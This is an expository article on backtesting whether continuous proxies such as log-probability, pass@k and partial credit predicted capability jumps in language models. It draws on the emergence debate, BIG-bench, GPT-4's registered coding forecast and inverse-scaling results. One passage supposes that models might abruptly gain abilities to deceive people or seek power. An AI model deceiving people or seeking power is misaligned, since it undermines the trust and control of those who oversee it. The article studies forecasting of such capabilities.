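# Retrospective tests of whether continuous proxies foresaw later capability jumps

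## What it takes to show that a proxy foresaw a jump

Some abilities of large language models, such as subtracting three-digit numbers or unscrambling words, look absent in small models and then appear over a narrow range of model size. Such a *capability jump*, a rise in score from zero or chance to well above it, is hard to prepare for because the scores of weaker models don't signal it. Researchers hope to find early signs in *continuous proxies*, graded measures that can change while the pass-or-fail score stays flat. A *retrospective test*, or backtest, checks whether a proxy would have predicted a past jump. The investigator fits a forecast on weaker models only, extends it to a stronger *target model*, and compares it with that model's actual result.

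The procedure is simple to describe and easy to get wrong, mostly because the person running the test already knows how the story ended.

### Models, loss and compute

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training raises the probability of the token that actually follows, over billions of examples. The *training loss* is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right token, so a lower loss means better predictions. A p of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.36, a p of 0.95 gives 0.05, and a p of 1 gives 0.

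Loss tends to fall in a regular way as *training compute* grows. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, usually estimated as six per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token of training text. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) also uses this estimate. For a clean comparison, the models should differ in scale and little else, so most tests use a *model family*, several sizes that one developer trains by the same recipe. Pythia, the family in that study, has eight members from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Its developers also saved copies partway through training, and these *checkpoints* serve as additional weak models.

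Benchmarks are mostly scored pass or fail, which discards this detail. An answer passes if it matches the reference or, on a multiple-choice question, if the model gives the right option the most probability. Small tests lose even more detail. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) point out in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that a test can only resolve success rates down to about one over the number of questions, so a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries looks completely incapable on a test of fifty questions.

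### Three proxies

The *log-probability proxy* is the logarithm of the probability a model assigns to a correct answer or a reference solution. Suppose two models, asked for the capital of Australia, both answer Sydney, but the weaker gives Canberra a probability of 0.02 and the stronger gives it 0.2. Both answers are wrong, but the proxy is higher for the stronger model, at −1.6 compared with −3.9. The proxy also works on long solutions. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* that an expert's worked solution contains a long series of local decisions, and that a model that cannot yet solve the problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps when given the earlier ones.

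A *resampled pass rate* is the fraction of successes when a model attempts the same problem many times. Suppose two models each attempt one programming problem 10,000 times, and the weaker succeeds 3 times and the stronger 40. A single attempt by each would almost certainly have shown two failures. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, which for a single problem with success rate p is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With 100 attempts, the weaker model's pass@k is 3% and the stronger model's is 33%. The formula applies to each problem separately, and *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) shows that using an average success rate in it can give the wrong result. If a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, two attempts per problem still solve exactly half, but putting the mean rate of 0.5 into the formula gives three quarters.

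*Partial credit* gives a model credit for each part of a task it completes. For example, a software repair might have four milestones: find the faulty file, reproduce the fault, write a patch, and pass the tests. A model that only finds the file gets 0.25 and one whose patch fails the tests gets 0.75, but both get zero under pass-or-fail scoring.

None of these proxies has to move before the ability does. Partial credit can jump as abruptly as the full score, as *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reports for three text-generation tasks. The log-probability proxy can also rise for reasons unrelated to the ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that a multiple-choice score should reflect how well the model tells right options from wrong ones, which the probability of the right option alone doesn't. If that probability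 goes from 0.1 to 0.2 while a wrong option's goes from 0.15 to 0.4, the proxy rises from −2.3 to −1.6 even though the model now favors the wrong option by a wider margin.

### Why a proxy can move first

The main reason to expect a proxy to give early notice of a jump is that per-token probabilities multiply across an answer. If an answer has ten tokens and all must be correct, the chance of getting it right is roughly the per-token probability raised to the tenth power. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo use this to explain sudden jumps in scores. In their account, loss falls smoothly with scale, so per-token probability rises smoothly, but raising that probability to the power of the answer's length produces a curve that looks like a sudden jump.

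The rest of this section uses a hypothetical family of four models, A to D, as an example. Each model is trained with ten times the compute of the one before it, and the task is to answer a question whose answer is ten tokens long.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Probability per token | Loss per token | Success on ten tokens | Forecast from A and B only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10²⁰ | 0.70 | 0.357 | 3% | in the fit |
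| B | 10²¹ | 0.80 | 0.223 | 11% | in the fit |
| C | 10²² | 0.90 | 0.105 | 35% | 25% |
| D | 10²³ | 0.95 | 0.051 | 60% | 42% |

From A to D the per-token probability goes up by 25 points and success by 57. On a test of twenty such questions, A would score zero more often than not. Zhao and Ren give the slope for a task of r steps with reliability q at each: success is qʳ, and it changes at a rate of r·qʳ⁻¹. At A's level, one more percentage point of per-token reliability buys 0.4 points of success. At D's level it buys 6. (The conversion from loss to probability adds a little to the effect, since, as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes, a given fall in loss raises the probability more when the loss is already low.)

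Multiplying per-token success rates to get a pass rate assumes that tokens succeed or fail independently, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo concede is untrue. Zhao and Ren avoid the problem by defining q as the chance of getting a step right given that all earlier steps were right, but someone then has to measure that chance. In practice, investigators must estimate the relationship between proxy and pass rate from data, and that relationship may be too weak to use. For example, an appendix to *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examines *token edit distance*, which counts the changes needed to turn a model's output into the right answer. On word unscrambling, it correlated only weakly with exact matches. The appendix reports a similar problem with a second continuous measure, and concludes that even a perfect forecast of that measure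 would be too noisy to be useful once converted into accuracy.

The other assumption, that per-token probability on the task itself improves smoothly, may be false. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes a model in which a network learns discrete skills one at a time, starting with the most common. Each skill appears abruptly, but the total loss falls smoothly because it is a sum over very many skills. In that case, someone watching training loss on general text would get no warning of a particular rare skill. This is a good reason to measure a proxy on the task in question, but it also means that a proxy can fail to foresee a jump even when it is measured correctly.

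### Running the test

The investigator must first define the ability. Zhao asks investigators to specify the sequence of models, the distribution of questions and the scoring rule. The distribution matters because an overall score can hide opposite changes on different questions. Suppose half of a benchmark's items are easy and half are hard. If success falls from 60% to 40% on the easy items while rising from 0% to 20% on the hard ones, the overall score stays at 30%. The investigator must also set a *usable threshold*, the success rate above which the ability counts as present for practical purposes. It depends on the use. A 5% success rate may be enough if a computer can easily check each attempt, while 95% may be too low if nobody checks. The threshold for the invented task is 50%.

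Next, researchers must choose the proxy before anyone sees the target's result, because with enough candidates some proxy will appear to have predicted whatever happened. Patel and colleagues tested 80 candidate proxies, although they were ranking 18 models on six hard benchmarks, not predicting jumps. The best single proxy, chosen with every result in view, had an average correlation of 0.62 with the true rankings. When they chose the proxy using four benchmarks and a random 60% of the models, then scored it on the other two benchmarks, the correlation was 0.54. For combinations of three proxies, it fell from 0.88 to 0.78.

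A retrospective test fits its curve to weaker models only. The 2025 backtest by Schaeffer and colleagues sets a cap on training compute, fits a curve to every checkpoint below the cap, extends the curve to the model trained with the most compute, and records the error. It then moves the cap and repeats. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto normally fitted on 47 models with no more compute than Llama-2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and tested on 30 stronger ones. For two arithmetic tasks, many models in the weaker group were already near-perfect, which made the forecast trivial, so they cut the cap to a quarter of its usual level. They also removed a benchmark of school mathematics problems from their predictors because it might contain the arithmetic they were trying to forecast, and they fitted all data cleaning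 on the weaker group alone.

A badly tuned weak model is a poor guide to what models of its size can do. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted loss curves on models of 4 to 34 million parameters, checked them at 67 to 134 million and kept 268 million for the final test. They could see no trend when they tried 4 training configurations per size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. Their use of a middle group is worth copying because it lets investigators compare curve shapes without using the models kept for the final test.

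Now the invented data. Put the cap at B. Between A and B the loss per token falls to 0.63 of its value for a tenfold rise in compute, and two more such steps lead to 0.087 at D. That is a per-token probability of 0.916 and a success rate of 42%. D in fact scored 60%. A straight line through the pass rates of A and B would have given 27%, so the proxy did earn its keep: it cut the error from 33 points to 18. (Two points always lie on some line, and a real fit would need more of them to show whether the line was any good.)

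The size of that error depends on the scale used to measure it. The forecast for the proxy was 0.916 and the actual value was 0.95, a miss of about 3 points. The forecast success rate was off by 18 points. On the scale that Schaeffer and colleagues use in their backtest, relative error in the negative logarithm of the pass rate, the miss was 70%. All three figures are correct, but an account that gives only the error on the proxy leaves out the part that matters to a user.

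The *lead* is the distance from the last model in the fit to the target or to the jump. It can be measured in compute, training steps or calendar time. In the invented example, it is a factor of 100 in compute, from B to D. A forecast's error means little unless the lead is also known. Lourie and colleagues drew several independent sets of 128 runs at each of four sizes and fitted a curve to each set. The curves agreed near the data but diverged beyond it. In *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024), the loss of one training method departed from its fitted curve within a tenfold extrapolation, and that of another within a thirtyfold one. If the fit in the invented example also includes C, the forecast for D improves to 55%, but the lead shrinks to a factor of ten. C also already answers a third of the questions, so little of the jump remains to be predicted.

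### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers who write that a jump was predictable may have done any of four things.

A retrospective test may redraw a known curve with a smoother metric. Plotting per-token probability instead of success for models A to D turns the sudden jump into a gradual rise. The best-known argument over emergence rests largely on such plots, many of them drawn from the BIG-bench collection of tasks. A redrawn curve proves that something was improving while success stayed at zero. But nobody made a forecast, and whoever chose the metric had already seen the whole curve.

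*Interpolation* among known models is prediction only in a limited sense. Estimating C from the curve between B and D gives 34%, close to the true 35%, whereas estimating it from A and B alone gives 25%. Interpolation therefore shows that a curve has an adequate shape between known points, but it greatly overstates how well the method predicts results outside them. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) gives a real example from image classification. Curves with exponents from −0.24 to −0.40 fitted their training range almost equally well. An exponent of −0.24 fitted that range best, but −0.40 best predicted performance beyond it. Halving the reducible error takes about 18 times as many training images under the first exponent and about 6 times as many under the second.

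A *backtest* restricts the procedure to data from the weaker models, so it proves more. It shows what the procedure would have forecast at that earlier point and how large the error would have been, but not that anyone would have chosen that procedure over the dozen others that looked sensible at the time. Even honest investigators can unknowingly let their knowledge of the result influence their choice of task, cap, proxy or curve.

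Only a *registered forecast*, recorded before anyone trains or scores the target model, removes that doubt. OpenAI made one for GPT-4's coding results before the model had finished training, and reported it in 2023. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The curves for tasks once described as emergent fit those models well. Their predictor was a summary of scores on other benchmarks rather than one of the three proxies above, but the same design applies directly to those proxies. Registration is slow and yields few cases, though, and one good forecast for one model can't show how often the method misses, which a backtest over many tasks can at least estimate.

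### Scores, thresholds and tasks that stayed flat

So far the invented forecast has been about how well D will do. Planners more often want to know when the ability will arrive, which is harder to predict.

The curve from A and B, when extended, reaches 50% success at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Interpolating between C and D puts the true crossing near 3.8 × 10²² FLOP. The forecast that was 18 points too low as a score therefore overestimates the compute needed to reach 50% by a factor of about eight. This factor is uncertain because no model sits exactly at the threshold. The results only place the crossing somewhere between C and D, so the overestimate could be anywhere from 3 to 31 times.

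When loss falls slowly with compute, a small error in predicted loss causes a large error in the compute predicted for crossing the threshold. If loss falls as compute to the power −α, halving the loss multiplies the compute required by 2 to the power 1/α, as Zhao and Ren work out. The fit on A and B has an α of about 0.2, so halving the loss takes 30 times the compute. If the predicted loss is 10% too high near the threshold, the predicted score drops only from 50% to 47%, but the predicted compute at the crossing rises by 60%. With an α of 0.4, it would rise by 27%. Predicting a calendar date also requires a forecast of how fast developers will scale up compute, which adds its own errors.

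A *miss* is an ability that appeared although the proxy gave no usable sign of it, and a *false alarm* is a signal for an ability that did not appear when forecast. Both depend on a rule for what counts as a signal. If the rule requires a forecast of at least 50% at D, the ten-token task is a miss, even though its forecast of 42% would have been informative to a planner. If the rule requires only 40%, the same forecast is a success. Researchers therefore need to fix both numbers in advance.

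A test can count false alarms only if it includes tasks on which no jump occurred. Suppose the invented benchmark has twenty tasks, including the ten-token task, and D crosses the threshold on eight. The rule flags nine tasks, including six of those eight, so it has two misses and three false alarms. An investigator who had collected only famous jumps would see just the eight and report that the proxy caught six of them. A rule that flags every task would look better because it would catch all eight, but it would also raise twelve false alarms that the investigator would not count. False alarms are a real risk with log-probability proxies, which can improve on tasks where the model keeps failing. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably, so investigators also cannot assume that a typical task follows its fitted curve.

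## 2022 to 2023: smooth curves behind sudden scores, and the call for a blind test

In June 2022 Jason Wei of Google and fifteen colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, which collected abilities that improved suddenly with scale in five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. They called these abilities emergent and concluded that nobody could predict them simply by extrapolating the scores of smaller models. The table lists some of these abilities and the scale at which each appeared.

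| Ability | Family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU benchmark) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Truthful answers (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
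| Telling word meanings apart (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows that a flat curve can mislead. GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, did no better than chance on it. Its developers suspected the cause was its architecture, which reads text only from left to right, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google then trained PaLM with the same left-to-right design, and the score jumped between the versions with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters.

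The scale at which a jump appears also differs between model families. GPT-3 began to solve three-digit arithmetic problems with about a fifth of the compute that LaMDA needed. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance, while LaMDA and GPT-3 models more than twice its size did not. The threshold in one family is therefore a poor predictor of the threshold in another.

Rising above chance is also a low bar. Gopher's jump on TruthfulQA took it to a little more than 20% above random guessing, and few users would call a model with that score truthful. Wei and colleagues set no threshold for usable performance, and they warn that an ability can emerge and then plateau below the desired level.

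### The curves underneath

BIG-bench is a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by researchers at many institutions. *Beyond the Imitation Game*, the developers' 2022 paper, identified seven tasks on which scores turned sharply upward at a certain model size. It also plotted a continuous proxy, the log-likelihood of the correct answer per character, which rose smoothly on the same tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues credit the BIG-bench developers with suggesting that the choice of metric might be partly responsible for the jumps.

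Wei and colleagues checked this on six BIG-bench tasks where LaMDA's score had jumped. If the loss on correct answers fell while the score was flat, the small models were improving in a way the score didn't show; if the loss was flat too, they weren't improving. The loss fell on all six tasks among models trained with up to about 10²² FLOP, whose scores were still close to random.

Three of the six tasks required a written answer: arithmetic with a modified rule, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, and word unscrambling. On these tasks, the loss fell faster from the point where the score jumped. A forecaster who extended a line through the small models' losses would therefore have predicted too little improvement.

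The other three tasks were multiple-choice, and there the log-probability proxy was more misleading. The average log-probability of the right answers rose with scale, but so did that of the wrong answers. The two curves separated only a little above 10²² FLOP, at about the scale where accuracy took off. (One of the tasks had just 32 questions, so its curves are noisy.)

The average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers can both rise, even though the probabilities of the options must add up to one. Wei and colleagues explain that this happens because larger models give fewer extreme probabilities. Suppose a small model answers two questions with two options each, gives its top choice a probability of 0.999 each time, and is right once. Its log-probability averages −3.5 for the right answers and −3.5 for the wrong ones. A larger model that makes the same choices with a probability of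 0.9 averages −1.2 for both. The proxy improves a great deal, but accuracy stays at 50%. A model that gave every option 0.5 would average −0.69, which is better still, without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

So on multiple-choice questions, log-probability can rise just because a model becomes less overconfident, without the model knowing more. The gap between right and wrong answers is a better sign of knowledge, but on these three tasks it appeared too late to give much warning. Wei and colleagues concluded that their loss curves didn't explain the jumps or make it possible to predict where they would happen.

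### Whether a behavior will appear, and when

The smooth curves interested AI safety researchers because dangerous abilities, such as deceiving people or seeking power, might also appear without warning. During 2022 some researchers proposed measuring the log-likelihood that existing models gave to a worrying behavior and tracking the trend. A rising trend would be evidence that the behavior would eventually appear, although it couldn't show when. This evidence could persuade developers to take a risk seriously, and it would let researchers test remedies before models produced the behavior on their own.

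Critics asked at what log-likelihood they should expect a task's score to jump, given only the smooth curve for that task. Nobody could name a value. This is a serious problem even for the modest claim about direction, because a forecast that a behavior will eventually appear can't be proven wrong if the forecaster can always wait for a larger model.

The discussion also lacked a control group. The smooth log-likelihood curves came from tasks whose scores had jumped, and nobody showed the curves for tasks whose scores had stayed flat. If those rose just as smoothly, a smooth rise would not help predict which tasks would jump. One could test this by shuffling the log-likelihood curves and asking someone to match them to the score curves.

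Data for such a control already existed. Two members of Wei's group had sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by how scores changed with scale, and on dozens of them even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance. Of 13 tasks involving visual reasoning, 8 were flat. But the loss plots in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* cover only the six tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped.

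Even with those plots, it would have been hard to tell which tasks were truly flat. With an ordinary prompt, PaLM models of every size scored 50%, or chance, on a BIG-bench task called Web of Lies. When the prompt led the models through intermediate steps, scores rose with model size from about 45% to about 100%. A proxy that had signaled this ability would have looked right or wrong depending on the prompt.

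Another objection drew on Wei's multiple-choice curves, which showed right and wrong answers becoming more probable together. Larger models are better at producing coherent text of every kind, so a coherent passage about deceiving someone will probably become more likely along with one about gardening. A forecaster would need to subtract this general improvement before interpreting the remaining increase, and it isn't obvious what text to use for comparison.

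Defenders of the smooth curves argued, reasonably, that the location of the jump depends on how long the answers are, what counts as success, and how much the model's preference for the right answer varies between questions, all of which one can measure in small models. If that preference grows steadily, accuracy climbs once the preference is large compared with the variation. On tasks with many steps, reliability at each step matters too. They also pointed out that the log-likelihoods and the scores came from the same questions, so a single underlying improvement was the natural explanation for both. Critics replied that a single task can have several parts, and that a rare but essential part can improve abruptly while barely changing the average.

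The defenders conceded that both sides were arguing about prediction without making any predictions, and they proposed a blind test. Someone who had not seen the large models' results on a task would receive the small models' log-likelihoods, the variation between questions and the definition of success, and would then predict the large models' scores. The defenders expected the test to succeed and offered to make the disagreement precise enough for a bet. The test would have taken little effort because the large models' results already existed, but the exchange ended without a test.

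### A different metric for the same outputs

In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues tested the suspicion about metrics experimentally, in a paper suggesting that emergent abilities might be a mirage. In their account of sudden scores, the per-token probability p rises smoothly, but accuracy depends on p^L, where L is the answer's length in tokens. Token edit distance is about L × (1 − p), so it falls linearly as p rises.

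This led to three predictions. Edit distance should improve smoothly where accuracy jumps. A larger test should reveal small but real success rates in the weaker models. And with each additional token in the answer, accuracy should shrink by a roughly constant factor and edit distance should grow by a roughly constant amount.

They tested these on the GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to the public, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. After seeing two solved examples, the models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Accuracy jumped on answers of four or five digits, while edit distance, computed from the same outputs, improved gradually. When the researchers generated more test questions, every model scored above chance on both tasks, including those that had seemed to have no ability. Answer length also had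 the predicted effects.

The larger test sets are the most useful part of this for forecasting. They left the metric alone and measured it more finely, so the result is already in the units that a user cares about. (OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, published the same year, relied on a similar idea.)

These predictions could have failed, but they concerned only the shape of the curves. None of them used the results of the other three models to predict a number for the largest. That would have been hard to get right, because the largest model has about 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, and the jump lies somewhere in that gap. With only four models, many different curves would look smooth.

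Even a perfect forecast of edit distance would not have been enough to predict accuracy, because models with the same average edit distance can have very different accuracies. Suppose a model's five-digit answers have an average edit distance of 1, counting only wrong digits. If each digit is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, accuracy is 33%. If the model makes exactly one mistake in every answer, perhaps because it always mishandles the same carry, accuracy is zero. If it gets four answers in five completely right and every digit of the fifth wrong, accuracy is 80%.

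Schaeffer and colleagues also surveyed BIG-bench, where they could not run most of the models. They used an *emergence score*, which divides the gap between a model family's best and worst results by the typical step from one model size to the next. Five models that score 1, 2, 1, 2 and 60% get an emergence score of 59, whereas five that score 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60% get a score of 4. Of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed possible emergence. They then examined a list of abilities that Wei had annotated by hand. The list has 137 entries, according to the 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. Only 4 metrics showed emergence there, and two of them, exact match with a reference answer and picking the right option, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

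The 92% figure is less striking than it looks. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, kept only the BIG-bench records scored with those two metrics or with a third, which measures word overlap, and still had 93% of the records they had at that stage. If nearly all results come from a few metrics, nearly all jumps will too, whatever causes them. The finding that jumps vanished under a second metric is better evidence, because it compares scores on the same task.

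Schaeffer and colleagues made one such comparison on tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy had jumped. They switched to the *Brier score*, which for a question with two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability assigned to the right answer, so lower is better. Under this score, the jumps disappeared. They don't always, since *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* later found a tipping point under the Brier score as well. Like the log-probability proxy, the Brier score can also improve while accuracy stays the same. In the example above, where two models each got one of two questions right, the overconfident model scores 0.50 and the more cautious one scores 0.41.

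Schaeffer and colleagues' last experiments produced jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the ability seemed to emerge suddenly. They got similar results by requiring image classifiers to label several images in a row correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump by itself, but not that a metric created any particular jump in a language model. The researchers say that language models may have emergent abilities that are not mirages.

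### Smooth in hindsight

The smooth curves in this debate were drawn from results already known, so none of them is a forecast. BIG-bench task designers had mostly chosen accuracy or exact match before anyone looked at how scores changed with scale. Researchers later introduced edit distance for arithmetic and the Brier score for multiple choice, in each case to make a known jump disappear. Almost any rising curve becomes straight under some transformation, and a forecaster in 2020 would have needed to know which one to use.

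Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that people who search BIG-bench for jumps will find some by chance, because it has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families to combine. The same objection applies to anyone who searches those metrics for a smooth curve.

The hindsight objection has limits. Partial credit for a nearly correct answer is an ordinary idea, and the Brier score dates from 1950, when its inventor used it to grade weather forecasts. Exact match is arguably the stranger choice for long answers. Applying the same two measures to new benchmarks and new models would be a fair test of whether they were chosen opportunistically. If progress still looked smooth, the suspicion of curve-fitting would be much weaker. But a forecast would still require converting the smooth trend into a predicted score.

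Boaz Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, illustrates the difficulty with an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. The height of the jump grows steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises suddenly, so someone who measures height can see the success coming. But for many real tasks, especially those that need a long chain of reasoning, nobody knows what to measure in place of height until a model has solved the task. Barak concludes that even a precise forecast of a model's loss may not show which tasks it will solve that a model trained with a tenth of the compute could not.

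His own research includes an awkward example. In *parity learning*, a network sees a string of ones and zeros and must work out whether certain undisclosed positions contain an odd number of ones. Error and loss both drop abruptly during training, so the loss can't be used to predict the drop in error. The network's weights on the relevant positions grow gradually, but an investigator can plot them only by already knowing which positions are relevant, which is what the network has to learn.

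### Predicting scores from other scores

Ye and colleagues came closer to a blind test than anyone in the 2022 debate, although they didn't use continuous proxies. They collected 56,143 results from BIG-bench, covering 51 models from six families on 313 tasks and subtasks. They hid some of these results and trained a small neural network on the rest to predict a model's score from its family, its size, the task and the number of solved examples in the prompt. They then checked the network's predictions against the hidden results.

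They reported accuracy as R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. Perfect predictions have an R² of 1, and predicting the average of the hidden scores for every hidden result gives an R² of 0. The table also shows the typical error (the root mean square), with scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Results hidden from the predictor | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
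| A random tenth of all results | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Every result for some pairs of model and task | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Every result for some pairs of family and task | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| A group of tasks, for a group of whole families | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| The largest GPT-3 model | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| The largest PaLM model | 0.15 | 0.27 |

The random split is the easy case, and its results overstate how predictable the scores are. If a model's scores with one and three examples in the prompt are in the training data, its score with two is fairly easy to predict. Tasks that Wei had labeled emergent were almost as predictable as the rest, with an R² of 0.94 compared with 0.95. A modified arithmetic task known for its sudden jump was among the most predictable of all. Ye and colleagues suggest that the network's training data already included the jump in other models, or in the same models with a different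 number of examples.

Only the last two rows of the table test extrapolation to a larger model, which a warning requires. The largest GPT-3 model has about 13 times as many parameters as the next largest, and the largest PaLM model about 9 times as many. For PaLM, the predictor did hardly better than guessing the model's average score for every task. These errors are a baseline that a continuous proxy ought to beat over a similar increase in model size, but the experiment can't show whether one would, because the predictor was not given log-probabilities.

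Ye and colleagues also measured how much hindsight can improve predictions. They normally chose their neural network's settings, such as its size, without looking at the target model's results. When they instead chose the settings that worked best on a tenth of the largest PaLM model's results, R² on the rest rose from 0.15 to 0.57, even though the network hadn't trained on any of those results. Anyone who picks a metric after seeing the large models' scores has seen more of the answers than Ye and colleagues used here.

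The predictor also forecast jumps that never came. Ye and colleagues found several such cases in the tests that hid pairs of family and task, and they describe overestimation as a common mistake, but they didn't count how often this happened. They had also removed every subtask on which all models scored zero, which eliminated many of the opportunities to forecast a false jump.

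## 2023: forecasts from thousands of attempts at each problem

The blind test proposed in 2022 never took place, but in March 2023 OpenAI reported something close to it. While GPT-4 was in training, the company registered forecasts of how well the model would write code, using only information available before training began. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (Achiam, Adler and colleagues, 2023) compared those forecasts with the finished model's results.

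The forecasts covered HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Each problem gives the opening of a Python function and a description of what it should do, and an answer passes only if the completed function passes all of the problem's tests. The proxy was a resampled pass rate from smaller models. The researchers took the logarithm of each problem's rate and averaged the logarithms. The average followed an approximate power law:

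−(mean log pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

Here C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants fitted to the smaller models. The forecast extrapolated across a factor of 1,000 in compute. Suppose the left-hand side of the equation is 4 for a model with a thousandth of the target's compute, which means a typical pass rate of 1.8%. If k is 0.2, the left-hand side falls to 1 at the target and the typical pass rate rises to 37%. If k is 0.15, the pass rate rises only to 24%.

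A mean of logarithms gives hard problems much more weight than an ordinary average does. Suppose a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 0.1% of the time. If its rate on the hard problem rises to 1%, its average pass rate barely rises, from 45.05% to 45.5%, but the typical rate implied by the mean logarithm more than triples, from 3% to 9.5%. This makes the measure sensitive to early progress, but a forecast of it doesn't translate directly into the share of problems a user would see solved.

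Achiam and colleagues set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six buckets by how well smaller models had done on them. The forecast for the third-easiest bucket, the one they charted, was very accurate. The others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest bucket. The report gives no figures for these errors. The shortfall on easy problems may have mattered little in practice, because the logarithmic scale magnifies small differences near 100%. If a model passes 97% of the time when the forecast was 99%, its −log(pass rate) is about three times the predicted value.

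GPT-4 solved 67.0% of HumanEval, up from 48.1% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Anyone using OpenAI's models saw a steady improvement in an ability that already existed. These scores cover the whole benchmark, so they don't measure the forecasts' accuracy. The forecast was still a long extrapolation from much weaker models, and OpenAI had committed to it in advance. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the method, so outsiders can't repeat the forecast.

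### Problems with no successes to measure

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the average can't include a problem that some model never solves. Achiam and colleagues therefore analyzed only problems that every model solved at least once within a large number of attempts. They suspected that the power law held for every HumanEval problem, but because of this restriction they couldn't check the hardest ones.

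The rule removes the problems that weak models have never solved, which are the ones where an early warning is most valuable. A warning is less valuable for a problem that a weak model solves once in a hundred tries, because the ability is already present and an investigator can watch it grow.

Investigators can keep a hard problem by dropping the weakest models instead, but this shortens the lead. Suppose a model with a thousandth of the target's compute solves a problem once in a million attempts, and a model with a hundredth solves it once in a thousand. With 10,000 attempts each, only the second model is likely to solve it, so the lead shrinks from a factor of 1,000 in compute to a factor of 100.

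The rule can also distort the estimates for the problems that remain. A model with a true success rate of 1 in 100,000 on a problem has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 attempts. If it does, the problem stays in the data with an estimated rate of at least 1 in 10,000, which is at least ten times too high. These lucky successes make weak models look better than they are, which flattens the fitted curve and makes the forecast for the target too low.

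### Hindsight Neglect

In *GPT-4*, the web page that launched the model, OpenAI conceded that "some capabilities are still hard to predict" and gave one example, from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe the 11 winners they chose from 99 submissions.

In the winning task called Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. In one question, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He plays and wins $5. The bet loses $46.70 on average, so the right answer is that he chose badly. But the prompt begins with ten solved examples in which good bets won and bad bets lost, so a model could conclude that it only has to report whether the player won.

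Small models guessed, but at around 10²² FLOP, models began to pick up the misleading pattern and their accuracy fell below chance. GPT-4 scored close to 100%. Four months earlier, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) had reported the same reversal in Google's PaLM models.

| PaLM model | Training compute (FLOP) | Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 46.7% |
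| 8 billion | 3.7 × 10²² | 20.0% |
| 62 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 44.8% |
| 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 88.3% |

A forecaster who had only the two smallest models would have predicted further decline. The 62-billion-parameter model would have shown, with about a ninefold lead in compute, that the decline had ended, but it still did worse than a coin flip. One reader of the contest's first-round announcement, *Inverse Scaling Prize*, noticed kinks in many of the winners' curves and suggested that larger models might reverse the trend. This was a good guess, but it included no number or date.

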